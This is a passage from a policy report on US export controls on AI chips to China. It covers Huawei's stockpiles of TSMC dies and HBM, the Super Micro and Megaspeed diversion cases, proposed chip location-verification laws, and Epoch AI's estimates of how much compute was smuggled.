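| HBM, if Huawei received 80 per cent | 10.4 million stacks | 1.30 million | 1.04 million |

The 2.9 million dies need 11.6 million stacks. If Huawei received more than about 89 per cent of the memory, it would run out of TSMC dies first, and with any smaller share it would run out of memory first. (With only 2 million dies, as in the lower estimate, the dies would run out first in either case.)

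In practice the memory mattered more, because Huawei had another source of dies. SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, could make Ascend dies, although many were defective, but no Chinese company could yet make HBM in large amounts. Each die that SMIC added also needed four stacks of HBM, which used up the memory faster.

Nobody outside Huawei seems to know exactly when its stocks of TSMC dies and memory ran out. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected the dies to last no more than another nine months and memory to limit production by the end of that year. Epoch AI later estimated that the memory would last a little longer. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 (about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs) would have used 7.6 million memory stacks. That would have left 2.8 million stacks at the start of 2026, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI expected Huawei to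 use up those stacks during the year.

Reports from 2026 fit that forecast. The 910C had sold out in China by late August, according to *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026). Sources told Reuters that its price had risen from about 90,000 yuan in January to more than 110,000 in September (*China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites*, The Standard). In November Huawei was reportedly telling some clients to find their own HBM, according to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026). *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume at the end of that month. But HBM was scarce worldwide in 2026, so the higher prices alone do not prove that Huawei's stock was gone.

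Some foreign memory kept arriving after the ban. SemiAnalysis alleged that in early 2025 a Samsung distributor called CoAsia supplied HBM to Faraday, a chip design company, which had it mounted beside a cheap processor and shipped to China. The ban covered HBM stacks sold on their own but not weaker chips that contained them. Chinese buyers could then melt the solder and recover the memory. Patel and colleagues believe this particular trade stopped after they exposed it. The reports from 2026 describe Chinese chipmakers relying on the grey market and paying several times what buyers elsewhere pay.

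### Chipmaking tools

Chinese companies also stockpiled chipmaking machines. Before Dutch controls took effect in 2023, SMIC had bought enough of ASML's older circuit-printing machines to process 85,000 advanced wafers a month, according to industry sources quoted by CSIS. But SMIC was short of American machines for etching, coating and inspecting wafers. The United States had banned sales of some of these machines to anyone in China, but banned sales of others only for particular buyers and uses.

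Two lesser-known Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, could therefore buy equipment that SMIC could not. The same sources say both told American suppliers they would make only less advanced chips, and denied any connection with Huawei. One source described the strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can", and the two companies never used some of the machines. SMIC allegedly agreed to buy the equipment in late 2024 and had received it by early 2025, along with tools from a Huawei plant. Moving the equipment to SMIC's advanced factory would have required a new American licence.

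CXMT, China's main memory maker, bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to put it on the Entity List. By September 2025 the United States had still not listed it.

Stockpiled tools last much longer than stockpiled parts. A factory uses an HBM stack once, but it can run an etching machine for years if it can get spare parts, maintenance and chemicals. The United States can therefore still limit the use of tools already in China by restricting those supplies, but it can't limit the use of finished chips this way.

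### Months of notice

Buyers can stockpile on this scale because a control takes time to prepare. Officials draft it, several agencies argue about it, companies lobby and journalists find out. ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right* criticizes Washington for signalling the HBM ban for nine months before acting. The press leak in August came about four months before the ban. Allen compared the result to a government that debates a surprise attack and settles on "attacking without the surprise".

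The final weeks before a ban takes effect can matter most. Samsung's 7 million memory stacks from December 2024 were enough for 875,000 910Cs before packaging losses, more than Huawei made in all of 2025. If the ban had taken effect the day it was announced, China would have had about 6 million stacks. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Huawei's share would have been 4.8 million, less than the 7.6 million it used by the end of 2025. Its production would have fallen months earlier unless it found more memory elsewhere.

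Chinese factories have even longer to buy chipmaking tools from allied countries. The United States usually exempts Japanese and Dutch companies from its own rules so that their governments can write matching ones. Patel and colleagues report that the matching rules often come six months later or not at all. In the meantime, Chinese factories place large rush orders, and Japanese suppliers profit from the higher prices while their American competitors are barred from selling.

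The United States could give buyers less notice by applying a rule to foreign companies from its first day and negotiating with their governments afterwards. But it depends on those governments to enforce the rules, and South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, would have good reason to object.

### How a stock loses value

A stockpiled chip goes on working at the same speed while newer ones get faster. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s are a useful example. With the 16-bit speeds that Blablová and Rahman list, the same total speed requires:

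| Chip | Year | Trillion operations a second | Chips needed to match 10,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 10,000 |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | about 3,150 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 | about 1,390 |

High-Flyer's stock of A100s lost about 86 per cent of its value relative to Nvidia's best chip in four years. Leading companies were also buying far more chips. By early 2025 Elon Musk's xAI had a cluster of 200,000 H100s, and High-Flyer's A100s amounted to less than 2 per cent of that.

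Stored parts can also become obsolete when chip designs change. Huawei's stored HBM is mostly an older type in 16-gigabyte stacks. The Ascend 950DT, Huawei's most advanced chip for 2026, needs faster memory in stacks of at least 24 gigabytes, so Epoch AI assumes that Huawei can use the old stacks only to make more 910Cs.

This loss is only relative, because the A100s can do as many calculations as they could in 2021, and better algorithms get more out of each one. Their combined raw 16-bit speed still exceeds that of the H800s DeepSeek used for V3, although V3's training relied on an 8-bit method that the A100 does not support. The old stock is therefore a small problem if the US aims to keep a lead in frontier AI. If the aim is to deny China a particular capability, such as a model that can find software flaws, the stock may become more useful over time as that capability requires less compute.

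### The four dates for each company

The government took longer to act on the A800 and H800 than to notice the problem with them. The problem with Huawei's HBM was already public before the rule existed. The date when the TSMC purchases became large comes from outside estimates.

| Purchase | Rule began | Buying reached scale | Detected | Route closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek: A100s | August to October 2022 | By mid-2022 | Lawful and before the rule | When the rule began |
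| DeepSeek: H800s, sold alongside the A800 | October 2022 | Before October 2023 | By December 2022, inside the US government | October 2023 |
| Huawei: TSMC dies | 2020 | 2024, allegedly | October 2024 | October 2024, when TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo; a wider US rule followed in January 2025 |
| Huawei: HBM | December 2024 | By December 2024 | Plan public from August 2024; size of the stock reported in 2025 | 31 December 2024, apart from later smuggling |

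## Super Micro and Megaspeed: alleged diversion of servers to China

After the United States banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023, Chinese companies could no longer legally buy chips of that class and use them in China. Some rented chips abroad, and others allegedly paid smugglers. The two largest smuggling cases to become public involve servers sold to companies in Southeast Asia. US prosecutors have charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. The government is also investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, but has not charged it, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

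### The charges in the Super Micro case

Super Micro Computer, a Californian company, builds Nvidia's GPUs into finished servers. On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three men:

- Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice president;
- Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a general manager in the company's Taiwan office;
- Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

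The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* lists charges of conspiracy to violate the export control law, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five each. Super Micro is not a defendant.

Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro allegedly assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, then delivered them to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, according to prosecutors. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to export them there.

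The indictment refers to the buyer only as Company-1. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) identifies it as OBON, a Bangkok company, citing unnamed sources. US authorities have not publicly accused OBON of anything, and Bloomberg could not reach it for comment.

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that most of them went to China, but the only amount they expressly say arrived there is $510 million, between late April and mid-May 2025. Anthropic says the defendants diverted the full $2.5 billion, which counts every sale as a diversion.

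Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the whole $2.5 billion worth of servers held about 80,000 GPUs, half of them B200s. At the same average price, $510 million would have bought about 16,000 GPUs, eight times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3. If the allegation is true, China received them over about three weeks.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required permits for AI chip sales to Thailand from 15 May 2025, may explain the rush. Import records that Bloomberg examined show OBON's server imports climbing steeply in April and May of that year. If OBON is Company-1, the alleged smugglers were buying ahead of a rule, much as Huawei had done with memory.

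### Company-1's data-centre capacity

Prosecutors allege that Company-1 could neither store nor use all the servers it was buying. Such a shortfall should be visible to outsiders. At eight GPUs to a server, 80,000 GPUs fill about 10,000 servers, each of which draws 10 to 14 kilowatts at full load. Together they would need roughly 120 megawatts before cooling, about as much as 100,000 American homes use on average. A company can't hide a data centre of that size, and an outsider can ask to see the large grid connection the data centre needs.

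A buyer that orders far more servers than it can run is either storing them for later or passing them on. The seller can check before shipping by asking for leases and power contracts. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to check whether a customer's data centre had the power and cooling for the chips it ordered.

Super Micro's compliance staff seem to have asked whether Company-1 had enough space. Prosecutors allege that Chang helped produce false leases to make it appear that it did, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Sales to Company-1 reached nearly $100 million in the quarter ending June 2024. The staff were suspicious by that October, when they audited the customer and temporarily stopped shipments. They stopped shipments again in April 2025 but quickly lifted the hold, and the alleged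 diversion of $510 million worth of servers began around the end of that month.

The defendants allegedly worked to remove these holds, and Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Company-1 was also a valuable customer, at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable.

### The dummy servers

Super Micro audited Company-1 again in August 2025. By then, prosecutors allege, the real servers were already in China, and the defendants had filled the warehouses with thousands of non-working copies. Company-1 also allegedly paid for one auditor's entertainment during the visit. A few days later, BIS asked for a halt to all shipments to Company-1, and the hold was still in force when prosecutors brought charges.

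The Commerce Department did its own inspection in December 2025. Sun and another broker allegedly prepared by bringing out some of the same dummies. Surveillance cameras filmed them using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, attaching these to the dummies and the boxes, and repacking everything in Super Micro's packaging.

An inspector who only counts boxes and reads stickers will find the right number of servers with the right serial numbers. Switching on a few machines and reading the serial numbers stored in their chips will reveal the fraud in minutes, but a customer has a plausible excuse for keeping the servers in boxes, since new servers can wait a long time for installation. The Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection. By then, BIS had been blocking shipments for four months.

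### The state of the case

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts: the three original conspiracies and another to obstruct justice. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that he made a deal with prosecutors on undisclosed terms and that the court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. His plea is strong evidence that somebody ran such a scheme, but it does not settle what Liaw knew or did.

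Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena, which might produce documents useful to the defence. Chang was still a fugitive in October.

Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the company was a victim. In August 2026 its independent directors reported finding no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, but the company dismissed some sales and support staff for breaking its policies. The company published few details (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). A board inquiry in 2024 had reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although the scheme was allegedly already under way by then.

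Taiwan and Singapore are investigating too. Taiwanese authorities detained four Super Micro employees for questioning in July 2026. In November, Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry said it was looking into possible false declarations about server purchases and complained that Super Micro had given it only limited help, as Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* reports. Super Micro says it has been responsive.

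### Megaspeed's 136,000 GPUs

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, buys Nvidia hardware and rents out its computing power, much of it reportedly to the Chinese company Alibaba. Renting to a Chinese firm was generally legal at the time if the chips stayed outside China. Investigators want to know whether any of Megaspeed's chips went to China.

The main public evidence is a gap between Megaspeed's imports and the equipment found at its sites, reported by Bloomberg and quoted by Epoch AI. From its founding to November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 GPUs. Nvidia's staff catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000, or 37 per cent of the imports, unaccounted for. Epoch AI thinks most of these were B200s and estimates that they amount to about 111,000 H100e, compared with 141,000 H100e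 for everything Company-1 bought from Super Micro.

The gap does not prove smuggling. Some servers may still have been in boxes or at sites that Nvidia did not visit, and the two counts may cover slightly different dates. Megaspeed could also have resold some lawfully. Epoch AI's calculations therefore allow for the possibility that none of these servers reached China, whereas they assume that at least half of Company-1's did.

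The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity while monitoring for chip diversion, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. In May 2025, the department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sale list a month later, but the department did not blacklist the company then, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. The Justice Department has since taken the lead in a criminal investigation.

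BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, demanded an explanation for the delay, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about it before the listing. Before that, BIS had not added any company to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Democrats in Congress are examining whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department's investigation.

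One of the other six companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions, belongs to Alibaba, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. Alibaba called the listing "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips.

Specialists disagree about how much the listing will do. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, noted that BIS had left out "Footnote 4", a label that extends American control over a listed company's purchases to many foreign-made goods. Since TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, he thought the listing would have almost no effect on Megaspeed's access to them. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, in Tom's Hardware, counters that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the omission matters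 mainly for weaker chips. Under the listing, BIS will still refuse licences for the stronger ones by default.

### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. The board reinstated him on 23 November, the day of the blacklisting, and he appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December.

Huang conceded that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘I need to be more careful’*. In May 2025 he had told reporters that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. He now attributed the smuggling to "our customers' customers' customer" and insisted that Nvidia had complied with the law and never knowingly diverted anything.

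Huang did not concede that Megaspeed was responsible, saying Nvidia had found no proof but was still investigating the company and its affiliates. He said Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed, many of which were still in boxes, and had come to feel that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, then put Megaspeed on the no-sale list. The Commerce Department had requested sales records a month earlier, so Nvidia may have had more than one reason to stop selling to Megaspeed.

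Huang said he had learned of the federal investigation of Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". If so, Nvidia kept Megaspeed as an approved customer for at least five months after its chief executive found out. The Los Angeles Times reported that Huang also told the committee he had a relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, from late 2024 to early 2026. US officials suspect her of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He does not believe it, and Beijing calls the claim groundless.

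It remains unclear who at Nvidia was supposed to catch such a problem. Lawmakers said that Huang had described Teter as responsible for export compliance, but that Teter had told them he was not. Nvidia's board has since set up a committee to oversee the matter.

### Smaller cases

Several smaller prosecutions have gone further in court. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips believed to have reached China. At about $30,000 each, those would be worth about $53 million, a third of the $160 million. The first figure reported in a smuggling case often includes goods that officials seized or that never left the country.

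In March 2026, the month of the Super Micro charges, prosecutors also accused three people of seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship to China through Thailand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* names them as Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English. In October, US authorities arrested the chief executive of another Californian technology company over an alleged $300 million worth of Nvidia servers, according to Tom's Hardware.

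Taiwan is bringing its own cases. In one involving 74 servers, prosecutors have charged nine people over the alleged smuggling of B300s. At the usual eight chips each, the servers would hold about 600 chips. That is small compared with Company-1's orders, but the B300 was among the best chips Nvidia sold.

The Information reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Smugglers had allegedly installed servers in real data centres outside China, waited for inspectors to approve them, and then dismantled the machines and shipped the parts. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom data centers" and found the idea far-fetched. In February 2026 an unnamed senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell chips in China. No court has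 tested either claim.

### Why detection was slow

Suspicions arose fairly early in both of the large cases. Super Micro's staff audited Company-1 in October 2024, and the Commerce Department began looking at Megaspeed the same year, but gathering enough evidence to stop the sales took much longer.

The law relies on sellers to check their own customers. A seller breaks the rules if it knows, or has reason to know, that a buyer will divert the goods, so it has some incentive to ask questions, but it also earns money from every order it approves. The indictment describes an extreme case, in which a senior executive with a seat on the board allegedly helped the customer deceive his own compliance staff. Even without forging anything, a salesman could argue for lifting a hold on the 11th most profitable customer.

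Bessent asked whether Nvidia knew its client or had sold to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". Nvidia says its checks have led to prosecutions of would-be smugglers. That doesn't rule out sales to shell companies, since a company can catch small traders and still miss, or prefer not to examine, a large account.

The government can do little of this checking itself. In 2025 BIS had only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and one covered all of Southeast Asia. They check all controlled goods, including aircraft parts and chemicals as well as chips. They need the host government's cooperation and usually have to arrange visits in advance, which gives dishonest buyers time to prepare. In the Super Micro case, four months passed between the hold on shipments and the Commerce Department's inspection.

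Resale through several companies makes enforcement harder. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the chips passed from Nvidia to Super Micro, then to Company-1, a logistics firm and brokers before they reached a user in China. Each honest company in such a chain has records of its own purchase and sale, but nobody has a record of where the chips ended up. If investigators close one trading company, its owners can register another.

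Gathering evidence for a criminal trial adds to the delay. Prosecutors have to prove what a defendant knew, often from encrypted messages and witnesses abroad, and they may keep an investigation secret to avoid warning the suspects. BIS can stop shipments on much weaker evidence. In both cases the sales ended after a request from the department, in August 2025 for Company-1 and in May 2025 for Megaspeed. The department could have made either request sooner, at the risk of cutting off some honest customers.

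### Checking where a chip is

Location verification would let a seller or regulator check a chip without visiting it. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so for a round trip of *t* milliseconds,

greatest possible distance = 150 × *t* kilometres.

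Suppose a company says its servers are in Bangkok, and a computer there receives a signed reply from one of their chips in 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 450 kilometres, and the nearest part of China is about 800 kilometres away, so it cannot be in China. The company could delay the reply, but that would only make the chip seem farther away. To make a chip in China seem to be in Bangkok, the company would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a machine near the checking computer, which is much harder than moving a sticker.

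Dummy servers would fail this test because they contain no working chip to sign the reply. If Super Micro had required every server to pass it within, say, 60 days of delivery, its staff could have known in 2024 that many of Company-1's machines were not where they should be, and could have refused the orders that followed in April and May 2025. The same deadline would have prevented Megaspeed from keeping boxes closed indefinitely. If the checks continued after installation, they would also detect the alleged dismantling of whole data centres.

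The method gets no response from a chip that is switched off or kept offline, and a missing response is only a reason to investigate. By then, a trading company set up for one shipment, the kind that worries investigators most in small cases, may have disappeared. The method therefore works best against buyers who need to make further purchases. It also cannot recover a chip from China, and it would not flag a server in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet.

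Nvidia already sells a service, Fleet Intelligence, that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips' use and health. In December 2025 Nvidia said the underlying software could also estimate a chip's location from the time messages took to reach Nvidia's servers. But the service is optional, so an operator who plans to smuggle chips will not install it, and Nvidia would again be checking its own customers. The service would be more useful if server makers refused to fill a second large order until chips from the first were sending reports through it.

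### The two bills

The Chip Security Act, as introduced in May 2025, would require controlled chips to have some form of location verification within 180 days of enactment. Companies with export licences would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been moved elsewhere or tampered with. This reporting duty addresses a weakness in both cases, where a seller could have private doubts for months before the government acted.

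Nvidia has opposed building tracking or remote-control features into its chips. It argues that hackers could exploit any hidden way in, and fears that foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. China encouraged that fear in July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a back door and cited the American proposals for tracking. The security objection applies more strongly to a remote "kill switch" than to location checks, because the timing test needs no means of shutting a chip down. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because a foreign buyer may refuse to let an American company monitor its data centre even if the software does only what its makers claim.

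A rule for new exports also would not cover chips already sold unless their owners agreed to update them. 180 days is a short time to design a security feature that skilled engineers in China will try to break.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block licences for advanced chips to China, as it can for major arms sales. That would restrain an administration that wanted to approve more sales, but it would not directly stop smugglers, who do not apply for licences. If Congress blocked legal sales, Chinese companies might pay more for smuggled chips. Opponents say the Act would slow American exports and move foreign policy decisions from the president to Congress. Supporters see it as protection against a president who trades security for a commercial deal. Blocking a licence would still normally require a resolution that the president could veto.

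Both bills had bipartisan support and were still before Congress when Huang testified. The Korea Times reported that lawmakers in both parties wanted to act before the end of the year. The Chip Security Act is much more relevant to Company-1 and Megaspeed than the other bill. It would still need people to follow up on chips that sent no signal, and it would not replace officers abroad or prosecutors.

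### The four dates for each case

BIS stopped the shipments ten months after Super Micro's first audit, and the alleged diversion of $510 million worth of servers to China took place during those ten months. Nobody has publicly established whether diversion happened at Megaspeed or, if it did, when it reached a large scale.

| Case | Rule began | Diversion allegedly reached scale | Detected | Route closed |
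|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro and Company-1 | October 2022, tightened October 2023 | During 2024, with a peak in April and May 2025 | Company audit in October 2024; BIS suspicious by August 2025 | August 2025, when BIS requested a hold; charges followed in March 2026 |
| Megaspeed | October 2022, tightened October 2023 | Not established; about 50,000 GPUs unaccounted for in figures running to November 2025 | 2024, when the Commerce Department opened its inquiry | June 2025, when Nvidia stopped selling to it; Entity List in November 2026 |

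## Epoch AI's estimate of how much compute has been smuggled

The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for nearly 90 per cent of the smuggled compute that prosecutors and journalists have alleged for 2024 and 2025. Nobody knows how much other smuggling went unnoticed. Epoch AI's median estimate in April 2026 was that a total of 660,000 H100e had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

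Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly what xAI owned at the time, and about a third of China's. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e by buying chips legally and making its own. On that basis, smuggled chips would be about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the range and more than half at the high end.

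### Two routes to the same total

Epoch AI made two estimates using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer picks a random plausible value for each unknown, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how widely the results vary. The diversion estimate starts with chips that allegedly left lawful supply chains outside China, and the resale estimate starts with the dealers who sell them inside China.

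A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then pass to a user in China, so both estimates should come to about the same total. (If a Chinese company smuggles chips through its own shell company, Epoch AI counts the final transfer as a resale.)

| Estimate | Median, H100e | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | about 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | about 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
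| Combined | about 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The two do overlap, but with ranges this wide they could hardly fail to.

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate, so a weighted average of the two medians would be below 615,000. The combined median is higher because Epoch AI instead averaged the simulated results, taking one from each estimate at a time.

Suppose, for example, that each estimate has three equally likely results, 300,000, 500,000 and 1 million, so both medians are 500,000. With equal weights, the nine equally likely pairs have averages, in thousands, of 300, 400, 400, 500, 650, 650, 750, 750 and 1,000, and the median is 650,000. The high result is further from the middle than the low one, so more of the averages fall above 500,000 than below it. The likely range also narrows, because an extreme average requires both estimates to be extreme in the same direction.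 The chance of a result as high as 1 million falls from one in three to one in nine.

That narrowing is fully justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent, but the estimates share some of their evidence. Several brokers whom journalists interviewed appear in both, and some of the servers on sale in China may be the ones from the Super Micro case. Epoch AI averages the estimates instead of adding them, so it does not count these chips twice, but a source who exaggerated would raise both estimates. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the published range.

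### How much smuggling goes undetected

Publicly alleged cases come to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. After Super Micro and Megaspeed, the largest involves about 10,000 H100s and a company called Aperia, and the smallest is a student with six chips. To get from these cases to a total, one discounts the allegations that may be false or exaggerated and then divides by the share of smuggling that anyone has detected:

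total = alleged compute × share of reporting that is accurate ÷ share of smuggling detected

If 80 per cent of the reporting is accurate, the alleged compute falls to about 226,000 H100 equivalents. The estimated total then depends on what share of smuggling is detected.

| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled, H100e |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2.3 million |
| 25 per cent | 0.9 million |
| 80 per cent | 0.28 million |

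Epoch AI's main text gives this range of detection rates, with a median of 25 per cent. One of its notes puts the upper end at 60 per cent, which would give a total of about 376,000. Epoch AI says the evidence does not let it choose confidently between the extremes.

Epoch AI's own median for diverted compute is 530,000 H100e, below the 0.9 million in the middle row, because it also discounts individual cases. It counts between half and all of Company-1's servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing GPUs. Using the midpoints of those ranges lowers the alleged compute from 282,000 to about 191,000 H100e, and the same formula then gives about 610,000, which explains most of the difference. Epoch AI also allows for doubt about the smaller cases, and its simulation does not simply multiply the middle values.

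Epoch AI based its 25 per cent detection rate partly on the rates for tax evasion (25 per cent) and corporate fraud (33 per cent), which it considers closer to chip smuggling than drug trafficking is. It argues that detecting past shipments is easier than seizing goods in transit, because catching one repeat offender can reveal years of smuggling. That is reasonable, but the rate still comes from outside the chip trade. A buyer of 80,000 GPUs leaves more traces than a student with six, so investigators may have found a larger share of the chips than of the smugglers. If so, the total smuggled would be nearer the low end of the estimate.

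However, cases can take a long time to become public. The charges came seven months after the hold on shipments to Company-1. By November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments had counted 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

The Information also reported a larger allegation about Megaspeed that month. Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang* recounts the report, which said that Alice Huang and a network of companies had moved at least 240,000 Nvidia chips to China since 2023, mostly H100s and H200s, worth about $7.5 billion in all. That is nearly five times the number of chips in Epoch AI's Megaspeed entry, and replacing the entry with this figure would raise the alleged total from 282,000 to about 411,000 H100e.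 But the $7.5 billion appears to include all $4.6 billion of Megaspeed's own imports, even though Nvidia's staff had found most of that equipment at the company's sites. A larger known total also would not necessarily raise the estimate of all smuggling in proportion, since investigators may now have found a larger share of it.

### The black market inside China

Dealers in China can advertise restricted chips fairly openly, because selling them there is legal. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors online and spoke to 25. Many had dozens of chips to sell each month. In August the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips, and spoke to 11. One vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000.

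Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,560 chips, which gives about 118,000 chips. The low ends would give fewer than 8,000 and the high ends 1.8 million. Epoch AI thinks about 82 per cent of smuggled chips go through dealers and buyers arrange the rest themselves, which raises the central estimate to about 144,000.

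The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, searched three Chinese marketplaces for chips. In its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist count 132 listings, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. A Chinese start-up founder had also told the Financial Times that year that China had more than 100,000 H100s. Listings are an uncertain guide to stock because a shop may advertise chips it does not have, and several shops may offer the same server. Grunewald and Fist call their data "patchy and likely unreliable".

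The Financial Times published the most detailed account of the market after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. Drawing on sales contracts, company documents and people with direct knowledge of the deals, it reported that more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips had entered China illegally in about three months. One reseller, Gate of the Era, reportedly handled almost $400 million of that. According to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*, Nvidia replied that it had no evidence of diversion and that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition, both technically and economically".

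Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. A full year at that pace would bring in 176,000 H100e, but Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000. Both figures could be right, since the newspaper could report only what its journalists could trace. Still, most of Epoch AI's estimate is smuggling that a thorough investigation did not find.

Official records document much smaller amounts. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments made between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million, through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. C4ADS considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips that the documents named. Public purchases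 continued into November 2026, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it’s not supposed to have*.

### The CNAS and ChinaTalk estimates

CNAS estimated smuggling in 2024, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added an estimate for 2025. The medians below are in H100e, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets. The CNAS figure is Epoch AI's conversion to H100e of about 136,000 chips, which CNAS rounds to 140,000.

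| Year | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | none | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.29 million) |
| Both years | none | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.59 million) |

ChinaTalk counted each of CNAS's 140,000 chips as one H100e. But CNAS assumed that about a third of them were A100s, each with about a third of an H100's computing power, so ChinaTalk's total should be nearer 415,000. Epoch AI's total is higher mostly because Epoch assumes the smuggled chips were faster. It estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumed.

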